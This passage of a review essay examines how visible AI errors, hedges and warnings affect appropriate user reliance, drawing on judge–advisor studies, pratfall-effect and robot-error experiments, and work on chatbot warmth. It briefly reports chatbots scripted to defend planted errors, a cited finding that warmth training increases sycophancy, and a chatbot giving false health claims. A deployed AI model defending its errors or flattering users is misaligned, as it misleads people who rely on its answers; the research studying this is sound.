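# Visible AI fallibility and appropriate user reliance

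## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

Visible fallibility is any sign a user can notice that an AI system is or may be wrong. The plainest sign is an error that the user catches, such as an incorrect sum or a citation to a court case that never happened. A hedge is wording or a label showing that the system is unsure of a particular answer, such as "this may not be right" or a confidence score of 55%. In a self-correction, the system withdraws or changes something it produced earlier. A standing warning is a notice that the system can make mistakes, and it stays on the screen whether the answer is right or wrong.

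Visible signs that an AI system can be wrong might help users accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. But users might also like the system more for seeming modest, without making better decisions. Or they might use it less overall and reject good answers along with bad. Researchers need to choose their measures carefully to tell these outcomes apart. Much of the research has measured something close to appropriate reliance instead of appropriate reliance itself.

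*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on how people work with automatic machinery and described cases where they relied on it too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Research on AI advice now uses "overreliance" for following the AI when it is wrong and "underreliance" for rejecting it when it is right.

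### Liking, trust and reliance

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. It confuses one of the names in its first reply, then apologises with a joke in its second, and she likes it better for that. She still does not trust it with medical questions, but the pharmacy has closed and her head hurts, so she follows its suggestion to take both tablets. The suggestion is wrong. She liked the chatbot more, still did not trust it, and relied on it anyway, which was a mistake. A questionnaire about her feelings towards the chatbot would not record that she followed its advice.

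Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes such as trust, then to intentions and finally to action, but other things can intervene along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice from someone they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice after deciding that it is still the best option available.

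Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Unlike trust or reliance alone, its definition depends on whether the AI is right, so assessing it requires knowing which answers were right.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI reveals only a limited amount about their actual reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendations at r = .425, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. Even perfectly correlated ratings would predict only how often people follow the AI, not whether they follow it when they should.

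### The judge–advisor experiment

To observe reliance directly, researchers mostly use a design that goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The participant, called the "judge", answers a question alone, sees an answer from an adviser, which may be a person or a computer program, and then answers again. The second answer may repeat the first, adopt the advice or fall somewhere between. The experimenter knows the correct answer and often pays for accuracy. Because the first answer is on record, researchers can attribute any change to the advice with some confidence.

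Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the work that followed and sorted it by the inputs and outputs of the exchange. The inputs include the judge's initial confidence, the kind of task, and what the judge knows about the adviser, such as the adviser's past errors and stated confidence. The outputs include the judge's final accuracy and how the judge uses the advice. To study visible fallibility, an experimenter changes one input, for example by adding a hedge to the advice for half of the participants, and compares the outputs.

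When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of advice use is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Take a judge who guesses that a tower is 200 metres high, sees an AI estimate of 300 metres and settles on 260. The judge has moved 60 metres out of a possible 100, so the weight of advice is 0.6. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it outright scores 1. (The measure has some awkward corners. It has no value when the advice equals the first answer, and researchers commonly record a move away from the advice as zero.)

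The formula does not include the tower's true height. If the tower is 310 metres high, the judge's error has shrunk from 110 metres to 50, and adopting the advice completely would have reduced it further. If the tower is 190 metres high, the error has grown from 10 metres to 70. The weight of advice is 0.6 in both cases. So when a study finds that a warning lowers the average weight from 0.6 to 0.4, we know that people moved less toward the advice, but we can't tell whether they were right to unless the study also separates good advice from bad.

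### Two rates instead of one

Schemmer and colleagues make that separation for questions with a fixed set of answers. They keep the judge–advisor procedure and compute two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the user kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. If a user was wrong and the AI right on 30 questions, and the user switched on 12, relative AI reliance is 40%. If the user was right and the AI wrong on 10 others, and the user kept their answer on 7, relative self-reliance is 70%.

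Both rates exclude cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because the final answer then does not show whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The older, simpler method uses only the advice and the final answer. It therefore counts users as over-relying if they start out wrong, receive the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it, even though the advice did not change their answer.

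Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict after each first answer and could then revise. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw which words had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 39% with this explanation and 30% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (72% against 69%). Trust ratings were also similar, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so any real gain in reliance behaviour did not show up in the trust questionnaire.

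The two rates are most useful when they move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants given explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than participants given explanations based on features of the case. But they kept their own right answers less often than participants who saw no explanation. Examples seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

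An overall score can hide the same thing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance, counted over all trials, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Scores rose because participants agreed more with advice that was usually correct, not because their judgement improved. The explanations pushed them towards the AI's answer by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and the share of wrong advice they overrode did not improve (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them in one of the comparisons).

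Researchers have not settled on one measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) collected 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten compared only the AI's advice with the user's final answer, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured how much good or harm the AI's influence had done. Many also reported how often users agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis rightly treat these figures as measures of reliance only, because they don't show whether the user or the AI was correct.

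The two rates depend on a two-step design that may make users look more independent than they are in daily use. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people outside the laboratory often see the AI's recommendation before they have formed a view, and that a participant who has just committed to an answer may cling to it.

### One hundred questions

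A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user cannot check the answers directly but can accept or reject each one. After rejecting an answer, the user works on the question alone and gets it right half the time, whether or not the AI was right.

Suppose the user accepts 90% of the AI's answers without knowing which are right. This gives the user 72 of the 80 right answers. The user then works through the 10 rejected questions and gets 5 right, for a total of 77. Now suppose a standing warning makes the user more suspicious, and they accept only 60% of the answers, again spread evenly across right and wrong ones. The user gets 48 right answers from the AI and 20 from the 40 rejected questions, for a total of 68, nine fewer than before.

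In the next case, the warning is replaced with diagnostic hedges, which appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. They mark 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 6 of the 80 right ones. The user accepts 40% of the hedged answers and 90% of the others. On average, the user therefore accepts 66.6 of the 74 right answers without hedges and 2.4 of the 6 with hedges. The user rejects 20 answers in all and solves 10 of those questions alone, which brings the total to 79 correct answers.

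| Answers the user accepts | Number accepted | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 90% of all | 90 | 72 | 18 | 77 |
| 60% of all | 60 | 48 | 12 | 68 |
| 40% of hedged, 90% of unhedged | 80 | 69 | 11 | 79 |
| Every unhedged answer, no hedged ones | 80 | 74 | 6 | 84 |

The user who accepts 60% of everything and the user who responds to the hedges accept nearly the same number of wrong answers, 12 and 11, but their final scores are 68 and 79 respectively. A study that reported only overreliance would make the warning and the hedges look about equally effective, because that measure doesn't distinguish better reliance from lower reliance.

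The benefit of the hedges also depends entirely on which answers they are attached to. If the same 20 hedges were scattered at random, landing on 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and the user reacted to them as before, the user would still accept 80 answers, but the score would be 74 instead of 79.

For an even change in acceptance there is a simple rule. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *u* for the user's accuracy on the questions taken back, and *a* for the share of answers accepted. If acceptance has nothing to do with whether an answer is right, then

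expected accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *u* = *u* + *a* × (*p* − *u*)

If the AI is right 80% of the time (*p*) and the user alone is right 50% of the time (*u*), each ten-point rise in acceptance adds three right answers per 100 questions. Higher acceptance reduces the number of right answers only when *u* is larger than *p*. For example, a user who would get 90% right alone goes from 81 right answers to 84 when acceptance drops from 90% to 60%. So a sign of fallibility that makes people uniformly warier of an AI helps users who are more accurate than the AI and harms those who are less accurate.

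Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same straight line for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one. The rule is harsher here because a user who cannot tell good advice from bad is right about a rejected answer only as often as the AI is wrong. If the AI beats chance, accepting proportionally fewer of both its right and wrong answers therefore always lowers accuracy. They also calculate that with an AI that is right 70% of the time and a user who accepts 70% of its answers, the final accuracy is 58% if the user accepts at random, but can range from 40% to 100% depending on which answers the user accepts.

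In the table, a user who accepts every answer scores 80, one point more than the user who responds to the hedges. Schemmer and colleagues set a strict test under which reliance is appropriate only if the user and the AI together do better than either would alone. A score of 79 fails that test because the AI alone scores 80. Participants in their hotel-review experiment also failed it, since their accuracy with the AI was not significantly different from their accuracy without it. A user could pass by rejecting every hedged answer and accepting every other one, which would score 84. Hedged answers are right only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for the user, while unhedged answers are right 92.5% of the time. The user who scores 79 loses five points by following the hedges only partly, and most of that loss comes from rejecting unhedged answers that were nearly always right.

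### Signs of overreliance in conversation

All of these measures need questions with known answers and a clear moment when the user accepts an answer. Conversations with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, often have neither. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note that a reply may be partly right, or may concern a matter of taste or personal life with no correct answer (*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, 2025). They also count it as overreliance when someone hands a task to a system that should not have it, and the user may then have no first answer to use for comparison.

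Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in people's behaviour during tasks. They had 77 participants use a chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. For the summary and the trip, they scored overreliance as the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each participant's results with and without the chatbot. A browser extension logged every click, scroll, keypress and paste, and the researchers used a clustering program to find sequences of actions that were associated with high or low scores.

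Participants who kept many of the errors in their trip plans pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited it. Those who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes reworked the text. In the ranking task, participants who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it before each choice, while others read its reply once and then completed the ranking themselves. When summarising, heavy users scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and inserted a block of text, while those who relied on it less changed particular words. Slow reading of the task before using the chatbot never appeared in the clusters with high overreliance.

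These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues interpret them cautiously. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and time pressure can lead people to copy and paste even without misplaced trust. There was also too little data to build a tool that could predict overreliance in a new user. Still, such traces offer a way to study reliance when no one records a first answer.

The remaining pattern is the most relevant to visible fallibility. In the ranking task, some participants paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a challenge to the chatbot. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" These participants had noticed that something might be wrong, yet this behaviour appeared only in clusters with high overreliance. They questioned the answer, read the chatbot's defence of it and then accepted it. One reported that the chatbot "convinced me". The cluster contained only nine people.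 The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to justify its planted errors whenever anyone asked, so participants might well have produced better rankings with a chatbot that conceded its errors.

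## The pratfall effect in people and robots

The pratfall effect is the reported tendency of a blunder to make a very able person more liked and an average person less liked. Psychologists first described it in the 1960s, after an experiment in which a quiz contestant spilled coffee. Robotics and marketing researchers have since used the idea to predict how much people will like machines that make mistakes.

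### The spilled coffee

In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) played tape recordings to 48 male students at the University of Minnesota. On each tape, a young man was apparently trying out for College Bowl, a quiz for university teams. In one version he answered 92% of the difficult questions correctly and described an excellent school record, both in class and outside it. In the other he answered 30% correctly and described ordinary grades and activities. There were two tapes of each version, one of which ended with him spilling a cup of coffee and apologising. The students then rated how much they liked him.

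| Candidate | Liking without the blunder | Liking with the blunder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able (92% correct) | 20.8 | 30.2 | +9.4 |
| Average (30% correct) | 17.8 | −2.5 | −20.3 |

Aronson and his colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that a superior person can seem superhuman and therefore distant, and that a clumsy moment makes him more human and so more attractive.

The interaction was statistically significant, meaning that the blunder affected the two candidates differently. The average candidate's loss was also significant, but the able candidate's gain, which is the part people remember, was not (t = 1.45, p < .18). If the coffee had not affected how much people liked him, chance alone would still produce a gap that large in roughly one experiment in six. With only about a dozen students per tape, a real gain could easily have missed significance, so the effect may well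 exist. However, about two thirds of the interaction comes from the average candidate's loss. The experiment gives much better evidence that an accident hurts someone who has just done badly than that it helps someone who has just done well.

A spilled drink is also very different from an AI system's mistakes. Spilling coffee on his suit did not change how many quiz answers the candidate knew, so listeners had no reason to think less of his ability. But when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the mistake is evidence of how well it does what people use it for.

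The accident also came at a favourable time, after listeners had heard the able candidate's whole performance. Someone who gets a false answer to their first question has no earlier good answers to weigh against it. The students only reported how much they liked the man. Aronson and his co-authors didn't ask them to choose between his answer to a question and their own, as they would have in a judge–advisor experiment.

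### Who warms to a blunderer

Later experiments suggested that the effect was less general. Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970), in *To Err Is Humanizing Sometimes*, divided observers by self-esteem. Those with average self-esteem liked an able person better after a blunder, but those with high or low self-esteem preferred the able person who didn't blunder. Deaux (1972), in *To Err Is Humanizing*, found a stronger effect among men than among women, so the original finding, which came from 48 men, may not apply as well to women.

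Mettee and Wilkins (1972), in *When Similarity "Hurts"*, varied the severity of the accident and measured liking and respect separately. In the minor version, listeners heard a cup spill and the speaker react with anguish. In the major version, the interviewer also turned hostile and the speaker apologised profusely. The minor accident did not make listeners like the able speaker more, and they respected him slightly less. After the major accident, they liked him significantly more and respected him about as much as before. They liked the less able speaker less after either accident, especially the major one. Some of the able speaker's gain in liking may have been sympathy over the interviewer's hostility.

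In the dissertation *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, Jones (1987) distinguished peripheral blunders, which have no bearing on the skill being observed, from central ones, which do. Jones expected peripheral blunders to be more endearing. The quiz candidates were incompetent, competent or superior, and the mishap involved a computer. Participants gave incompetent and competent candidates higher ratings for liking, respect and admiration if they blundered, but did not do so for superior candidates. This is close to the opposite of the 1966 result, in which the weak candidate suffered from a blunder and the outstanding one seemed to gain.

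Psychologists also disagree about the cause. Aronson's explanation requires someone who seems too perfect to be approachable. Mettee and Wilkins thought that observers compare themselves with the blunderer and feel uncomfortable watching a mishap happen to someone much like them. Yechiam and Hochman (2013) suggested in *Losses as Modulators of Attention* that a mishap makes people pay closer attention, so an able person's strengths and a weak person's failings both stand out more. This last explanation applies most easily to machines, because the other two would require people to find a machine intimidatingly perfect or to compare themselves with it.

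### Small flaws in products

Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, found a similar effect with products. Mentioning a minor flaw after good points can make a product more attractive, which they called the blemishing effect. They showed 141 people a description of hiking boots with an orthopaedic sole and a five-year warranty. One version offered the boots in many colours and the other in only two. Some participants also had to count how often they looked away from the screen, which left them less attention for the boots. These distracted participants were more interested in buying the boots when there were only two colours (4.26 against 3.29 on a seven-point scale). Participants who could concentrate were more interested when there were many colours (4.24 against 3.36).

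The same reversal appeared in actual sales. An experimenter offered cheap, chilled chocolate bars to 235 students, some just before an exam and others walking around campus. In half of the offers, the bar was visibly a bit broken. Students waiting for an exam bought an average of 0.41 bars each when the chocolate was broken and 0.21 when it was whole. Those walking around bought 0.25 when it was broken and 0.43 when it was whole.

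Ein-Gar and colleagues think that people who aren't concentrating settle quickly on a first impression, and that a small flaw then makes them look back at the good points, which now seem even better. If so, the flaw should help only when it comes second, and a further experiment with boots supported this. Distracted participants rated the boots at 2.17, on a scale from −3 to 3, when a picture of a damaged box followed the list of features, but only 1.45 when the picture came first. The order made no difference for those who could concentrate. In a related finding, an irrelevant negative review placed among positive ones increased preference for a product, which *Positively useless* (2017) attributes instead to shoppers feeling more confident that they had the full picture.

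The chocolate experiment goes further than the coffee experiment because it measured what people did. If users of AI respond as the students did, a small flaw would raise enthusiasm mainly among people who are busy or distracted. This would be dangerous because these people are the least likely to check an answer. The experiment did not involve advice, so applying its result to AI is a conjecture.

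### Robots that stall, stammer and interrupt

The best-known attempt to find the pratfall effect in a machine used NAO, a small humanoid robot. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people, mostly students, answer ten questions from the robot and then carry out ten tasks with LEGO bricks. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It worked properly with 24 participants. With the other 21, it made eight mistakes in about twelve minutes. It interrupted one answer, twice fell silent for 15 seconds, stopped in the middle of a word, repeated one sentence six times, got stuck on the word "yellow", failed to grasp an object the participant was handing it, and told the participant to throw three LEGO blocks on the floor.

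Participants liked the faulty robot more, rating it 4.30 out of 5 against 3.93 for the other (p = .044). They did not find it significantly less intelligent, and its score was slightly higher, at 3.33 against 3.23. When asked afterwards about the mistakes, ten people made positive comments, for example that the mistakes were funny, and seven made negative ones.

Mirnig and colleagues took this as confirmation of the pratfall effect, but the results match it only partly. The experiment did not compare a highly able robot with a mediocre one, so it could not show whether the benefit of a blunder depends on ability. The results also did not support the proposed mechanism, that mistakes make a robot likeable by making it seem more human. The faulty robot scored lower for human likeness (1.97 against 2.33), though the difference was not significant. One participant said that a flawless robot would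 have been frightening because it would have seemed too much like a person. The evidence for the gain in liking is also weak, since it was the only significant difference among three rating scales and would not remain significant after the usual correction for testing all three. Most participants had never dealt with a robot before and many laughed at the faults, so they may have liked the faulty robot more simply because they had more fun with it.

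The robot's faults, like the coffee, were peripheral. Its job was to ask questions and give instructions, and it never got a fact wrong. Mirnig and her co-authors suggest this as one reason its intelligence ratings held up.

Errors in the task itself seem to have a different effect. In an experiment by Ragni and colleagues (2016), described by Mirnig and colleagues, people competed against a robot at reasoning and memory. When the robot made errors, participants enjoyed the contest more, but they rated the robot less competent, reliable and intelligent, and they performed worse themselves. Two online surveys, by Lee and colleagues (2010) and Brooks and colleagues (2016), found lower ratings for robots whose failures affected the person they were serving.

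Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted by reaction*, tested a cartoon-like robot that kept a diary. Their 197 participants entered their plans for the week and their hours of sleep, and the on-screen robot then read these back with mistakes, swapping Monday with Wednesday, Thursday with Saturday, and bedtime with waking time. Before and after the task, participants answered twelve questions about their empathy for the robot, such as whether they would want to protect it if others took advantage of it. Their average score fell from 37.81 to 34.83 out of 60, and they became less willing to forgive its errors. Participants who saw the robot react to the entries with gestures and comments thought it showed more emotion, but their empathy also fell.

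This looks like the reverse of the pratfall effect, and the error was certainly central to the task, because a diary has to get the days right. But no participant met an error-free robot, so it's impossible to tell how much of the decline came from the errors and how much from the dullness of typing in a timetable, which Tsumura and Yamada themselves suggest as a possible cause.

### Doing what a faulty robot asks

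Liking and empathy are only attitudes. There is less evidence on behaviour, and it suggests that people often keep following a robot after its faults have lowered their opinion of it.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem and colleagues (2015) compared a robot that behaved correctly with one that made errors. According to Mirnig and colleagues, participants rated the correct robot as significantly more trustworthy and reliable, but the faults did not affect how well they performed the task. The robot also made odd requests, such as asking participants to throw another person's mail in the rubbish. Participants seemed to know this wasn't right, but they complied as long as the action was not disastrous and could be undone.

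Something similar happened with the LEGO blocks. Of the 19 participants who had a faulty robot and a usable video recording, 17 threw the blocks on the floor and two bent down and placed them there. The earlier faults did not stop any of them from obeying, but the result can't show whether the faults made people more or less obedient, because the other group never received the request.

Robinette and colleagues (2014) studied a higher-stakes situation in which a simulated robot guided people out of a dangerous area. After the robot's first error, people's attitude towards it worsened significantly, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time. In the terms used for AI advice, the visible error reduced trust but not reliance.

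### AI that breaks social norms

Some of the NAO robot's faults were breaches of manners, such as interrupting, and others were malfunctions. In *Off the Mark*, a Marketing Science Institute working paper, Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022) tested whether this difference matters to consumers. They call an error technical when the system fails to carry out the task, and social when it carries out the task but violates shared norms in doing so.

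In the first two of their four studies, participants imagined asking a voice assistant to tell a joke in front of family and friends, then rated how likable the assistant was.

| What the assistant did | First study (268 people) | Second study (339 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Told an inoffensive joke | 5.84 | 5.32 |
| Told an offensive joke about blondes | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Needed the request three times, then could not help | 4.15 | 4.78 |
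| Did not respond at all | 3.81 | 4.38 |
| Told a racist joke | 3.69 | 3.46 |

The assistant that told the joke about blondes scored slightly lower in both studies than the one that made no error, but neither difference was significant. Mueller and colleagues say that this supports "the notion of the pratfall effect", which is a generous reading because the pratfall effect is a gain in liking, and here there was none. They acknowledge that their result differs from that effect and suggest that a faceless assistant may never seem remote enough for a blunder to make it seem closer. Some participants may also barely have counted the joke as an error, since the assistant did tell one, as requested.

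Their third study is more useful for the question of reliance because it separated cognitive trust, in the assistant's ability, from affective trust, in its care and good intentions. The 301 participants imagined asking the assistant for music, and it played an ordinary pop song, played a song with explicit lyrics or failed to respond. Affective trust was about the same after the explicit song as after the ordinary one (3.73 against 3.93), but cognitive trust was significantly lower (4.50 against 5.16). Both were lower still after no response, at 2.71 for affective trust and 3.43 for cognitive trust. The explicit song therefore mainly damaged confidence in the assistant's ability, which is presumably what matters when someone decides whether to accept an answer.

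Participants only imagined these events, including an assistant embarrassing them in front of their relatives. The closest measure of behaviour was a question about whether they would use the assistant again.

### From liking to reliance

Anyone who argues from the pratfall effect to greater reliance on AI needs four premises:

1. A blunder makes a very able person better liked.
2. People respond to a machine's blunders as they would to a person's.
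3. The mistakes that users see in AI systems are blunders of the endearing kind.
4. People follow the advice of an adviser more when they like that adviser more.

The claim about able people has some support, but less than its fame suggests. The original gain was not significant, and later experiments found it only for some observers or some accidents. Jones found no benefit for superior candidates.

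The evidence that the pratfall effect extends to machines comes largely from one small experiment with NAO, in which the robot's faults made people like it more but did not make it seem more human. People did not like the voice assistant more after its minor lapses, and they felt less empathy for the diary robot after its errors. The effect could occur with charming robots that people meet once in a laboratory but not with software they use every day.

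The evidence that mistakes can be endearing comes from mishaps such as spilling coffee or getting stuck on a word, whereas inventing a court case or giving a wrong dose is an error in the AI's main task. In Ragni and colleagues' contest, people enjoyed playing against the robot more when it made errors of this second kind, but they also thought it less competent, which gives people a reason to follow it less.

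None of these experiments measured whether a blunder made people like an adviser more and therefore take more of its advice. The robot studies that observed behaviour found that attitudes could fall while compliance stayed the same, so there is little reason to assume that greater liking would increase reliance. The closest evidence for such a link is the rise in chocolate sales, which occurred only among distracted buyers.

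Even if all four premises held, they would show that a pratfall increases reliance, but not that it makes reliance more appropriate. Spilled coffee is no more likely to accompany a wrong answer than a right one, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. Any extra acceptance would therefore apply equally to right and wrong answers, which would help only users who are less accurate than the AI.

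## Warmth and competence as separate judgements

A user may find a chatbot charming and still doubt its arithmetic, or trust a blunt one completely. Social psychologists explain this by treating warmth and competence as separate judgements. Warmth is how friendly and well-intentioned someone or something seems, and competence is how capable it seems of doing what it sets out to do. In 2002, Fiske, Cuddy, Glick and Xu proposed the stereotype content model, in which stereotypes form along these two dimensions.

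*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) applies the model to chatbots, defining warmth as the degree to which a chatbot's replies lead users to infer good intentions. It cites *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) as evidence that people judge machines this way. Perceived warmth also seems to affect trust. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people watched videos of a robot advising a player in a shell game. Participants expected to trust the robot more when it behaved warmly, partly because they perceived it as warmer.

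An error could affect either judgement. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, users may think it less competent, which is a reason to follow it less. Playing a song with explicit lyrics, for example, mostly made the imagined voice assistant seem less competent. If a chatbot stumbles over a word, users may find it endearing, as the pratfall effect would suggest, and think no worse of its ability. They might also take an error as a social offence, as they would if a colleague kept interrupting them, and think the system less warm.

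### An expressive robot that interrupts

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of social offence in the brain as well as in people's answers and decisions. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening, and for the others it stayed motionless.

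Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the sessions. In one task, the participant chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In another, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could then change his ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds of conversation and tasks. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the participant to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

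Trust ratings dropped sharply for both the expressive and the motionless Pepper robot. The rate at which participants changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. When the expressive Pepper made errors, but not when the motionless one did, activity rose in two brain regions, one that monitors uncertainty and broken norms and another that people use to work out what others intend. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, also rose during the errors, and participants with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less.

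In a Fortune article, four of the researchers wrote that errors damaged trust and influence "whether or not the robot was expressive", and explained that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded to the errors (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). Yet Fortune headlined the article *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, and George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* makes a similar claim. The confusion comes partly from the paper's abstract, where Topoglu and colleagues concluded that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", although the stronger responses they listed in support were in the brain and hormones. They also traced a chain from brain activity through oxytocin to lower trust and less influence, but only in exploratory analyses.

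The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people process an expressive robot's error as a social offence, but little evidence that they rely on it any less because of this. It can't show how much of the lost influence came from offence, because Pepper both interrupted, which is rude, and argued illogically, which is evidence of poor judgement. The participants were all young men. The errors came in the last round, when participants may have been tired, although the researchers report that smaller checks with a varied order found effects in the same direction. There is no correct ranking of paintings, so the drop in influence is not evidence of whether reliance became more appropriate.

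The NAO robot in the pratfall research also interrupted people, and they liked it more for its faults. The two results are compatible because one concerns liking and the other trust, and people may well like a robot more for being rude but stop taking its advice.

### A friend and a servant

Even if warmth does not prevent an error from damaging trust, it might reduce the damage. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) tested this for learned trust, the trust people form through their own dealings with a system. In each of seven rounds, 132 students in Shanghai received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to let a chatbot called Tobi invest in digital art. Tobi spoke casually to 67 of them, calling them "friend", and formally to the other 65, calling them "master". Hidden research assistants wrote Tobi's messages from a script. The investments always lost money in the fourth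 and sixth rounds.

Students gave the friend more coins than the servant in both the first round (76 against 66) and the second (82 against 69), but their trust ratings after each of these rounds were about the same for the two versions. After the first loss, ratings fell by 1.53 points out of 10 for the friend and 2.58 for the servant. The drop in investment did not differ significantly between the two versions, and neither did the later recovery in ratings or investment.

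The researchers concluded that friendship with an AI softens violations of trust and makes recovery smoother, citing "relatively stable investment behaviors". Their tests support only a softer fall in ratings. The study also had no version of Tobi with an ordinary manner, so the word "master" may have put students off as much as "friend" appealed to them.

The difference in the first round is more relevant to reliance. Tobi had no record yet, so the friend received about ten extra coins only because of its manner. Five of the seven rounds turned out well, so giving the extra coins was not necessarily a mistake, but the students could not have known this in the first round.

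### A warm chatbot beside a search engine

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth using questions that had correct answers. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from the chatbot, and three of the six answers were wrong. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!" and to include emojis, emotional language and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a Google search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

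The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues treat this as their main finding about warmth and conclude that warmth leads to overreliance. But the warm style also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer (p = .057). For someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot, these estimates imply a rise to about 67% for wrong answers and 66% for right ones. Although only the first result is statistically significant, the two effects are too similar to give any reason to think that warmth affects wrong answers more. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the estimated effect was smaller and not significant (p = .077), so the general tendency to agree with a warm chatbot also needs confirming.

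Warmth made no significant difference to how many questions participants got right, unsurprisingly, because agreeing with the chatbot more often helped on half of the questions and could only hurt on the other half. Unlike in a judge–advisor experiment, participants did not answer before they saw the chatbot's answer, so we can't tell how many changed their minds. But the two styles were assigned at random, so comparing them is still fair.

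Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check. The researchers treat this trust as something participants already had, but they measured it after the task, so the chatbot's answers may have influenced it. People were also more likely to check when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Neither the warm style nor the correctness of the answer had a detectable effect on checking.

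Visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy either. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. The advantage may come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

When participants judged a question too hard for the chatbot, they rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Overall, they were slightly less accurate on those questions. So a sign that only lowers perceived competence may not improve reliance any more than one that raises perceived warmth.

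### Friendly talk and false health advice

The two judgements can also influence each other. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar compared more and less conversational versions of a chatbot that gave false information to 477 people, who believed they were testing a new health assistant. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

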